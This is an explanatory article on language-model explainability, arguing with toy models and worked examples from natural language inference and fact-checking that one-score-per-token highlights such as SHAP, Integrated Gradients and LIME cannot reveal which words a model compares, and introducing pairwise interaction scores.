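# Why highlighting single words misses how distant parts of a text work together in language-model reasoning

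## What a highlight shows and what an interaction is

A highlight explanation tries to show why a language model gave a particular answer by assigning one importance score to each word in the input. The scores are usually displayed as colour, with darker shades for more important words. Highlights belong to explainability, the field of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of neural networks understandable to people. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that highlights apply broadly because most methods work on a finished model without retraining it.

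*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Highlights showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. One score per word could expose this fault because a word like "Posting" indicated the class by itself.

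In many language tasks, the answer depends on how parts of a text relate to each other. For example, whether a document refutes a claim depends on how a phrase in the document relates to a phrase in the claim, and the two may be far apart. A list of scores for single words can mark both phrases as important, but it can't show that the model compared them. Richer explanations therefore score combinations of words by their interaction, which is the part of their joint effect on the output that remains after subtracting their separate effects.

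### Two tasks that compare texts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails a second text (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 labelled sentence pairs for this task. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

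The running example is a pair of sentences discussed in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023). The premise is "Two women are running" and the hypothesis is "Two men are walking". The correct label is contradiction, but only if both sentences describe the same scene, because two women could run past while two men walk nearby. Bowman and colleagues give the similar example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if there was a single boat. They therefore had both sentences describe the same scene. Under that convention, the pair contains two contradictions, "women" against "men" and "running" against "walking". None of the four words is contradictory alone, since "women", for example, would fit a hypothesis about two women.

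In language-model research, fact-checking means deciding whether written evidence supports or refutes a claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims, which annotators checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Fact-checking differs from natural language inference mainly because the system must first find its evidence in a large set of documents. It then makes much the same decision, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

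Here too the answer depends on relations between phrases. The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" because both name Kauai, but "Hawaiian" conflicts with "Fiji's". Sometimes the related phrases are in different texts. To support a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. About 17% of the claims in FEVER require evidence from more than one sentence.

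Two words can also seem to contradict each other when they don't. "Shakira is a Colombian singer" seems to refute "Shakira is Canadian", but a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore advised annotators to choose the third label unless they found more explicit evidence.

### Tokens, spans and masking

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The running example has eight tokens if we count each word as one. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens that means something by itself, such as "two women" or "are running".

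To find out what a token contributes, researchers commonly use masking, which means hiding or replacing chosen parts of the input and running the model again to see how the output changes. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The sequel truly elevated the original". Masking the third and fourth words leaves "The sequel … the original", with a placeholder for each masked word.

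The value function f(S) is the model's output score when only the parts in the set S stay visible. For a classifier, f(S) is often the logit of the predicted class, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. A model that writes free text has no such single score, so *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures how probable the model's original output remains after part of the input is hidden. (That paper uses S for the hidden parts, but here it always stands for the visible ones.) An input of n parts has 2^n possible sets S, so the eight words of the running example give 256 masked versions, and twenty words give more than a million.

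Researchers can hide a word in several ways, and the choice can affect the result. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes methods that insert a neutral value, methods that average over many possible replacements and methods that train a separate model for each subset of features. Deleting "women", for example, turns the premise into "Two are running", which is still grammatical and fits the hypothesis better than the original did. A text full of placeholders may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so its score may reflect that difference more than the missing word.

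### How the main highlight methods compute their scores

Every highlight method produces a list of numbers, one for each input token. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing explanation methods all work by removing features, but differ in how they remove them, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence. Methods based on gradients or attention weights produce the same kind of list in other ways.

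The simplest method, leave-one-out, masks one token at a time. The score of token i is f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except i), so a full highlight takes one run of the model per token plus one for the intact text. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, uses this formula with f as the probability of the predicted class. A large positive score means the word supported the prediction, a negative score means it pushed the model away from the prediction, and a score near zero means the prediction did not depend on the word.

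*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores a word by how much the log-likelihood of the correct label changes when the word is removed. A negative score means the model did better without the word, so negative scores can help find the causes of errors. In a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" had a strongly negative score.

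**Gradients.** A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when those numbers change very slightly. Computing it for all tokens at once takes little compute, and many researchers multiply it by the embedding to score each token. But a gradient only describes how the model behaves very close to the given input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

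**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy, which is to add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. If F is the model's output, the score for dimension i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

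In the small example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. A token's score is the sum of the scores over the dimensions of its embedding. In practice, the method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

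**LIME**, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, fits a surrogate, a simpler function that imitates the model on masked versions of one input. It represents each version as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each visible word and a zero for each hidden word, and gets the model's output for a random sample of these rows. It then uses least squares to fit a weighted sum of the ones and zeros to these outputs, counting versions closer to the original text more heavily. The weights in the sum are the highlight scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words with a non-zero weight, to keep the explanation short enough to read. They acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, and they suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and reporting this to the user.

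**Shapley values.** This method comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Suppose that one reveals the words of a text one after another, in some order, and notes how much the score changes when each word appears. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

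where N is the set of all n parts and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this quantity into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that simply add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, absent features must receive nothing, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Eight words already have 40,320 orders, so practical versions work from samples. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one replaces its weighting of the masked versions with a particular formula.

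Many language models contain attention mechanisms, which compute weights for how much each token should contribute when the model builds its representation of the text. These attention weights are positive and sum to one, so they look like ready-made importance scores. In a transformer, the usual design of current language models, every token has a set of weights over other tokens, and this repeats in many parallel units ("heads") and in many layers. Making a highlight requires reducing all of these weights to one number per token.

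A common way to turn attention weights into a highlight is to take the weights from the special token that represents the whole text. *Learning to Explain* (2026) notes that earlier methods often averaged attention weights over heads or looked in only one direction, and so may have discarded useful information. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) instead uses a technique that follows the weights through successive layers. Attention weights are values for pairs of tokens, but turning them into a highlight discards the pairing.

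Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. In one negative film review, the model's attention weights emphasised "waste". They constructed different weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged, and they argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for it. A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation", summarised in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), objected that such artificial weights do not perform as reliably as the ones the model learned. This objection weakens the claim that attention can never explain a prediction, but it gives users no reason to treat a heatmap of attention weights as a measurement of influence. Leave-one-out and Shapley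 values at least attempt to measure influence.

### What two words do together

The running example shows what an interaction is if "running" and "walking" stay masked throughout, so that only "women" and "men" can produce a contradiction. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Visible words | Contradiction score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither "women" nor "men" | 0 |
| "women" only | 0.1 |
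| "men" only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The interaction of two parts is

f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither),

which here gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7. The last term is there because each effect counts from the same starting point. The joint effect is f(both) − f(neither), and the two separate effects are f(first) − f(neither) and f(second) − f(neither). Subtracting the separate effects from the joint one takes the starting point away once and adds it back twice. There is also a second way to read the number. Revealing "women" raises the score by 0.1 when "men" is hidden and by 0.8 when "men" is visible. The difference, again 0.7, is how much the presence of one word changes the effect of the other.

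Highlight methods have to include this 0.7 in the scores of single words. Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Women" contributes 0.1 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so its average is 0.45, and the same is true of "men". Each word receives its own 0.1 plus half of the interaction, and the two scores add up to 0.9, the score with both words present. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which includes the whole interaction, so the two scores add up to 1.6. A linear surrogate that gives all four versions equal weight also assigns 0.45 to each word, but its prediction for every version is off by 0.175, a quarter of the interaction. None of these highlights shows the 0.7, and a model that only added up the contributions of the two words could have the same Shapley values.

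A positive interaction, or synergy, occurs when parts of a text have more effect together than separately. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Highlight methods attribute positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails", as if each were positive on its own. The double negative makes the sentence positive, and removing "never" changes the model's judgement to negative.

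A negative interaction means that the parts are redundant, because they provide some of the same information. The running example has one too. We can treat "women" and "men" as one part, kept or removed together, and "running" and "walking" as another. Either contradiction is enough to settle the label, so suppose we give each part alone a score of 0.9, both together 0.95 and neither 0 (these numbers are also invented). The interaction is 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.85. The same eight-word input can therefore have synergy within a pair of words and redundancy between two such pairs.

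It follows that an interaction depends on what else is visible. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the general form for parts i and j when a set S of other parts is already present:

$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S).$$

If "running" and "walking" are visible from the start, the score is 0.9 when one or neither of "women" and "men" is visible, and 0.95 when both are. The interaction between "women" and "men" falls from 0.7 to 0.05, although the words and the model are the same. Methods that give a pair one score for a whole input have to average over such situations in some way.

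*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) argues that the signed value of an interaction is only the difference between synergy and redundancy. A value near zero can therefore mean either that two parts do not interact or that strong synergy and strong redundancy cancel out.

Whether two words interact also depends on the scale of the output. For example, a classifier might have a logit of −4 with neither word visible, −2 with only one visible and 0 with both. The words' effects add up on that scale, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of about 0.28. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach different conclusions about whether two words interact because one used logits and the other probabilities.

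The order of an interaction is the number of parts in it. The effect of a single word has order one, and the interaction of a pair has order two. An interaction of order three is what remains of the joint effect of three parts after accounting for the single words and the pairs among them. Most work on tasks such as natural language inference stays at order two. Token-pair explanations score pairs of tokens, such as "women" with "men", and span-pair explanations score pairs of spans, usually one from each text, such as "two women" with "two men".

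### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drives the model's output. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers rely on substitute tests. Comprehensiveness tests measure whether removing the explained tokens changes the answer, and sufficiency tests measure whether keeping only those tokens preserves it. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, check whether the predicted label changes, while Ray Choudhury and colleagues also measure how far its probability moves. Plausibility, by contrast, is the extent to which an explanation matches what people find reasonable, and researchers often estimate it by comparing the explanation with words that human annotators marked. In the running example, an explanation that names only "women" and "men"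 is plausible, and it is sufficient if those two words alone preserve the answer. It would still fail on comprehensiveness, because "running" and "walking" contradict each other even when "women" and "men" are removed.

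## Why one score per token cannot show which words were matched

Suppose a highlight of the running example marks all four contradictory words, "women", "running", "men" and "walking". Keeping only these words preserves the answer and removing them changes it, so the highlight does well on both tests of faithfulness. But it doesn't show whether the model compared "women" with "men" or with "walking".

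A highlight cannot show which words a model matched, because it has only one score per word, too few to record what every pair of words does. The usual ways of computing those scores therefore give the same result for some models that pair the words differently. These models also behave differently when someone removes words, so the highlight is missing information about the model itself.

A highlight of n tokens contains n numbers, while n tokens form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The eight words of the running example form 28 pairs, and a text of 100 words forms 4,950. These counts alone don't prove that a highlight loses information about pairs, because one number could in principle hold a whole table of pair scores in its decimal places. But the main highlight methods (leave-one-out, gradients, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and ordinary least-squares fits) don't do this. They are all linear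 in the model, so adding two models together adds their scores. Even if no word has any effect of its own, recovering the pair effects from such a highlight means solving n equations with n(n − 1)/2 unknowns. This can succeed with three tokens, which give three equations and three unknowns, but four tokens give four equations and six unknowns, so many different sets of pair effects fit the same highlight.

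### Two models with the same highlight

Four words are therefore enough for a proof. Keep the other words of the running example visible throughout, and write 1 for a visible word and 0 for a hidden one. Here are two toy models of the contradiction score:

$$f_A = \text{women}\cdot\text{men} + \text{running}\cdot\text{walking}$$

$$f_B = \text{women}\cdot\text{walking} + \text{running}\cdot\text{men}$$

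Model A compares "women" with "men" and "walking" with "running", matching people with people and actions with actions. Model B compares "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men", which is not a sound way to find a contradiction. Both models give a score of 2 when all four words are visible.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each word at the full input | 1 | 1 |
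| Integrated Gradients from zero, each word | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of each word | ½ | ½ |
| Weight of each word in a linear fit over random masks | ½ | ½ |
| Output after hiding "women" and "men" | 1 | 0 |
| Output after hiding "women" and "walking" | 0 | 1 |

The leave-one-out scores are equal because hiding any one word changes exactly one product from 1 to 0, which lowers the output from 2 to 1. For the gradient, we let the four values vary continuously. The slope for "women" is then the value of the word it is multiplied by, which is "men" in model A and "walking" in model B. Both words have the value 1 at the full input, so the slope is 1 in both models.

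Integrated Gradients raises all four values together from 0 to 1. When they reach α, the slope for each word equals its partner's value, α, which averages ½ along the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) does the same calculation for a single product of two features and also finds that the Shapley values are ½ each, because a word adds 1 to the output only if its partner is already visible, and the partner comes first in half of all orders.

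For the linear fit, let each word be visible with probability ½, independently of the others. The best linear approximation to a product xy is then x/2 + y/2 − ¼. Each model adds two such products, so every word gets a weight of ½ in both. The linear fit also accounts for the same share of the output's variance in both models, two thirds. Reporting the quality of the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommended for LIME, would let users see that the highlight has missed something, but not what it missed.

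The last two rows of the table show why the difference matters. Without "women" and "men", model A still detects the contradiction between "running" and "walking" and gives a score of 1. Model B falls to 0, because each of its products is missing a word. Any prediction based on a highlight must give the same drop for both models. Adding the two Shapley values predicts a drop of 1, which is right only for A, while adding the two leave-one-out scores predicts a drop of 2, which is right only for B. A score for the pair distinguishes the models, since the interaction between "women" and "men" is 1 in model A and 0 in model B.

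The methods agree because model A is symmetric. Its formula stays the same if "women" and "men" are swapped, or if one whole product is swapped with the other. Through such swaps, every word can take the place of every other, so any method that uses only the model's outputs and treats all tokens alike must give the four words equal scores. Exchanging "men" and "walking" turns model A into model B, but because the scores are equal, the highlight stays the same. The proof therefore also covers methods of this kind that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover methods that use the network's internal values, such as attention weights. It also does not show how often trained models resemble model B, only that a highlight could not reveal it if they did.

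### When either word is enough

A text with two words has only one possible pair, but a highlight still can't show how the words work together. For example, it can't show whether the model needs both words (AND) or only one of them (OR).

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word visible | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one word visible | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both words visible | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |
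| Shapley value of each word | ½ | ½ |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 1 | 0 |

Under AND, the word revealed second contributes everything, while under OR the word revealed first does. Each word comes first in half of the orders and second in the rest, so all the Shapley values are ½, although the interactions have opposite signs. Integrated Gradients from zero also gives ½ in both cases if we write OR as x + y − xy. The linear fits over random masks have the same weights and differ only in their constant, which is −¼ for AND and +¼ for OR and does not appear in a highlight.

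Leave-one-out distinguishes the AND model from the OR model, but its result for OR is misleading. It gives both words a score of zero, although either word alone produces the full output. The two redundant contradictions in the running example are close to this case. With the scores we invented earlier, removing one contradiction lowers the score by only 0.05, so a reader might conclude that neither mattered. Computing both Shapley values and leave-one-out scores would be enough to tell AND from OR. Combining methods doesn't help with models A and B, because each method gives A the same scores as B.

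*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) explains a model's output using both AND and OR effects. An AND effect disappears when any of its words is masked, while an OR effect disappears only when all of them are. A sum of such effects can reproduce the model's output on every masked version of a text, but more than one sum can do this. For example, the OR model above can be written as a single OR effect of 1, or as two single-word effects of 1 each plus an AND effect of −1. The method therefore has to learn how to divide the output between the two kinds of effect.

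### What the published theorems establish

Several theorems reach related conclusions for whole classes of models. None of them is specifically about matching words, so their conditions matter.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that, except in trivial cases, transformers cannot represent additive models, which give each token a weight and output the sum of the weights. The proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Attention weights sum to one, so an attention head outputs a weighted average of one vector per token. If all the tokens are the same word, these vectors are identical, and their average is the same however many there are. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input and produces the same output, whatever the length of the text. An additive model, by contrast,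 adds the word's weight again with each repetition. Leemann and colleagues extended the argument from one layer to any number of layers.

The theorem assumes a transformer without positional embeddings, the numbers that carry each token's position in the text. Leemann and colleagues argue that this assumption makes little difference in practice, because a network would have to undo the averaging for an enormous number of possible texts. They also trained unmodified models on artificial texts made from ten words with known weights, so that the correct log odds (the difference between the two classes' logits) were exactly the sum of the words' weights. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs for repetitions of "perfect", which had a weight of 1.5, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and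 too low in long ones.

This result concerns a single additive formula that must hold for all texts up to a given length. A highlight only has to describe one text and its masked versions, and the theorem doesn't measure how badly a sum fits those. It also doesn't show that transformers match words, because averaging alone creates interactions. Suppose "great" has a value of 2, "the" has a value of 0, and both receive equal attention. "Great" alone scores 2, but "the great" scores 1. The effect of each word depends on the other, even though the model never compares them.

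Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores, a value and an importance, and the importance determines how much weight the value gets in the average. When they removed up to ten tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, but it did only about as well as SHAP on a standard test that depends only on the ranking of the tokens. Two scores per token still can't show which words were matched, because by the swapping argument above, the four words would have the same values and importances in models A and B. Leemann and colleagues note that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases or clauses.

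*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any list of single-feature scores can predict the effect of adding or removing features. The insertion error for a set of features is the gap between the sum of their scores and the change in output from adding them. The deletion error is the same gap for removing them. Some deletion error is unavoidable even for a product of two features that are both 1. Removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1, so each score would have to be 1, but their sum would also have to be 1 rather than 2.

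For larger products, You et al. added up the errors over all 2^d subsets of d features and used a linear program to find the smallest total possible with one score per feature. They also proved that scoring groups of features can reduce this total to zero if the groups match the products in the function. For model A, the right groups are "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", and each group gets a score of 1. Hiding "women" and "men" affects only one group, so the predicted drop is correctly 1. In model B, the same two words belong to different groups, so the predicted drop is correctly 2.

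You and colleagues conclude that the errors of single scores grow exponentially with the number of features. This is a conjecture based on curves they fitted to results for 2 to 20 features, and it concerns the total error over all subsets, whose number doubles with each added feature. On the fitted curves, 20 features give a total deletion error of about 185,000, but an average of only 0.18 across about a million subsets. For insertion into a sum of two overlapping products, the total is about 200 and the average about 0.0002. For insertion into a single product, a score of zero for every feature is wrong for only one subset, the full one. The theorem proves that single scores must make some errors on products, but it does not show that a typical prediction gets worse as texts get longer.

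*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), examines a different weakness, in methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. The methods must also be linear in a narrow sense: if a model has no interactions, each feature's score is the same as if that feature stood alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. The paper proves that when a user wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature, such as whether it rises or falls, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than random guessing. The scores depend partly on the model's behaviour near the baseline, which may be far from the actual input. Changing the model near the baseline can give the feature any score without changing how the model behaves near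 the input.

The proof requires continuous inputs, a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to include the altered ones. Neural networks usually meet the last condition. In experiments with networks trained on real tabular and image data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient if the changes are small enough.

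The theorem holds even for a model with one feature, so it does not depend on matching pairs. A method that scored pairs as well as single features, with all the scores adding up to the output, would return the same single number for that model and fail in the same way. The theorem also has little bearing on masking, because a word that is either visible or hidden cannot change slightly. It applies more naturally to Integrated Gradients on embeddings. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but this is wrong because SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

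Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This is easy for models A and B, because one run with "women" and "men" hidden gives the answer that five kinds of highlight could not.

### Do highlights already contain the interactions?

Shapley values can include interactions between words. In models A and B, the words have no effects of their own, so their Shapley values come entirely from interactions. It is therefore not literally true that SHAP "ignores feature interactions", as Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) write in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*. The same objection applies to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), which says that Shapley values do not account for interacting effects when features combine in a non-linear way.

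Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, make the objection precise. They proved that the scores from fourteen methods are all weighted sums of two kinds of effects, those of single features and those of interactions. The methods differ in how much of each effect they assign to each feature. Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room from the objects in it, with the output

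$$f = 3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}.$$

If all three objects are present, the output is 5. Shapley values give the book its own 3 plus a third of the interaction, or about 3.67, and the desk and the lamp about 0.67 each. Leave-one-out again counts the whole interaction for every object involved, so its scores are 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign a feature's own effect entirely to that feature, assign an interaction only to the features involved in it, and distribute the whole interaction among them. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet all three conditions. They also meet them in both model A and model B, where they still give identical scores, so a fair division is not enough to recover the pairing. If we write a(i) for the effect of token i alone and a(i, j) for the interaction of i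 and j when nothing else is visible, and if there are no interactions of higher order, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = a(i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} a(i,j).$$

The sum runs over all possible partners of token i, like the total of one row in a table of pairs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) keeps the whole table. It splits each pair's effect equally between two cells and puts what remains of each feature's SHAP value on the diagonal. Adding up each row gives the highlight, but nobody can reconstruct the table from the highlight because many different tables have the same row totals. The accurate complaint about Shapley values is therefore that they include interactions but don't show which tokens interact.

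The division can also hide how much a feature matters. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the three features are independent, each averages zero, and each equals 1 in the case being explained. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, even though resetting X₁ to its average lowers the output by 1 and resetting either X₂ or X₃ lowers it by 2. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that when the output is a product of independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share whatever its value. For example, if two such features equal 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets ½.

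Readers who supply the missing pairs themselves are guessing from their knowledge of English. Anyone who sees "women", "men", "running" and "walking" in colour will pair the nouns with each other and the verbs with each other. This is often a good guess, but the reader would make the same one for model B. It fails when the model does something unreasonable, which is when an explanation is most useful.

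Sometimes several guesses about which words the model matched are reasonable. In the earlier example about Kauai, suppose a highlight marks "Fiji's" and "largest" in the claim and "oldest" and "Hawaiian" in the evidence. The model may have contrasted "Hawaiian" with "Fiji's", which is a good reason to reject the claim, or "oldest" with "largest", which is a bad reason because an island can be both.

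Highlights work best on tasks in which one part of the input stays fixed. Suppose a user has one claim and wants to know which words in the evidence counted against it, so "men" and "walking" are always visible. Both toy models then reduce to women + running, an additive function that a highlight describes perfectly by giving each of the two words a score of 1. That is enough for this user, and there is some evidence that highlights also suffice on certain real tasks. But the scores hold only for this claim. If the user deletes "men" from it, model A depends only on "running" and model B only on "women", which the original highlight does not show.

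### Correlation, attention and opposite meanings

Two words interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the other. This is easy to confuse with correlation, which means that the words tend to occur together in the data. Even if two words always appear together, a model can simply add up their effects, in which case they don't interact. You et al. blur this distinction when they describe their theorem as a result about "highly correlated features". The function in their proof multiplies the features together, and the proof involves no data distribution.

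Correlation can still enter through the way one hides a word. Sivill and Flach discuss the function X₁ + X₃ in a dataset where X₂ and X₃ are always equal. The model never uses X₂. But if one replaces each hidden feature with values that are likely given the visible ones, seeing X₂ is as good as seeing X₃, so X₂ gets half of the credit for X₃. The two features also have a negative interaction, because once one is visible, the other adds nothing. If one instead replaces each hidden feature with a fixed neutral value, X₂ gets no credit and there is no interaction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the difference as a change in the meaning of "feature absence", not in the model. In text, if one hides "New" in "New York" and lets a language model fill the gap, it will usually restore the word.

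*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits a feature's score into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from correlation. In its example, the correlation part is zero for independent features and grows in proportion to the correlation. The paper compares this with Shapley residuals, an earlier measure of what single scores leave out. The residuals were above zero for independent features and fell to zero at one level of correlation, because they mixed the two sources.

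Correlated features also make highlights unstable, which is a separate problem. Caraker and colleagues found that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed could change which features ranked highest. In their example, a credit model has two correlated inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio, and either can come out as the main factor. Scoring pairs would not fix this, because the retrained models rely on different features.

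A large attention weight between "women" and "men" doesn't show that they interact either, because later layers may ignore what one token contributed to the other. In the proof by Leemann and colleagues, a word repeated k times gets an attention weight of 1/k at each position, so adding repetitions changes the weights but not the output. Two words can also interact without any direct attention between them. The token that represents the whole text can collect information from both, and a later layer can combine it.

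"Running" and "walking" conflict in meaning whether or not a model compares them. In model B their interaction is zero, while "women" and "walking", which do not conflict, have an interaction of 1. A list of opposites taken from a dictionary may therefore be a plausible explanation, but it is not evidence of what the model did.

### What distance adds

The proof does not depend on where the words are, so a highlight loses the pairing of neighbouring words just as it loses the pairing of distant ones. But the layout of the text helps readers more when the words are close together. When "New" and "York" are highlighted side by side, people can read them as one phrase, and some explanation methods join such neighbours automatically.

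In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested how people read such colours. They recruited 100 people online and showed them 150 sentences from Wikipedia, with words shaded by their supposed importance to a fact-checking model. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random for 64 participants and came from SHAP values for the other 36.

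Participants' ratings of a word's importance depended partly on its neighbours. With random shading, a darker word on the left made a medium-shaded word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase. If the two did not belong together, a darker neighbour made the word seem less important. With SHAP values, the phrase effect came from the neighbour on the right instead. The word's own shade was by far the strongest predictor of its rating. But the neighbours had an effect even when the colours were random, so participants must have used their own knowledge of phrases when reading the explanation. Jacovi and colleagues studied only adjacent words and did not examine which words the model had combined.

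A word in the evidence and a word in the claim have no such visual link, and the number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of marked words. Suppose a highlight marks k words in each text with the same colour, and the model multiplies each marked word in one text with exactly one marked word in the other. For k = 2, the two possible models are A and B. With five marked words in each text, there are 120 pairings, and by the same swapping argument, all 120 models have the same highlight.

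## Scoring pairs of tokens

A table with one score for every pair of tokens would show which pairs of words models A and B match. It is easy to fill in if the two words in a pair always interact to the same degree. When their interaction depends on what else is visible, the methods differ in how they summarise it across situations.

A third toy model brings out these differences. Model C gives a score of 1 as soon as one of model A's two comparisons succeeds, and still only 1 if both do:

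$$f_C = \text{women}\cdot\text{men} + \text{running}\cdot\text{walking} - \text{women}\cdot\text{men}\cdot\text{running}\cdot\text{walking}.$$

This is closer to the running example, where either contradiction is enough to determine the label. "Women" and "men" still matter only in combination, but the two pairs are now redundant.

### The Shapley interaction index

Write Δᵢⱼ(S) for the interaction of tokens i and j when the tokens in S are already visible. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this quantity over every possible S:

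$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

In *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens interpret the weights as probabilities. Every size of S is equally likely, and so is every set of a given size. In a four-word text, picking a pair leaves two other words. The case where neither is visible has weight 1/3, each of the two cases where exactly one is visible has weight 1/6, and the case where both are visible has weight 1/3.

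In model C, "women" and "men" have an interaction of 1 unless both verbs are visible. The verbs alone then produce the full score, so the interaction is 0. The index is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 0 = 2/3. For "women" and "running", the interaction is 0 except when "men" and "walking" are both visible. Either word then completes a contradiction and the other adds nothing, so the interaction is −1 and the index is −1/3. The index is positive for words that the model compares and negative for words that can stand in for each other. In model A, where context makes no difference, the same two pairs score 1 and 0.

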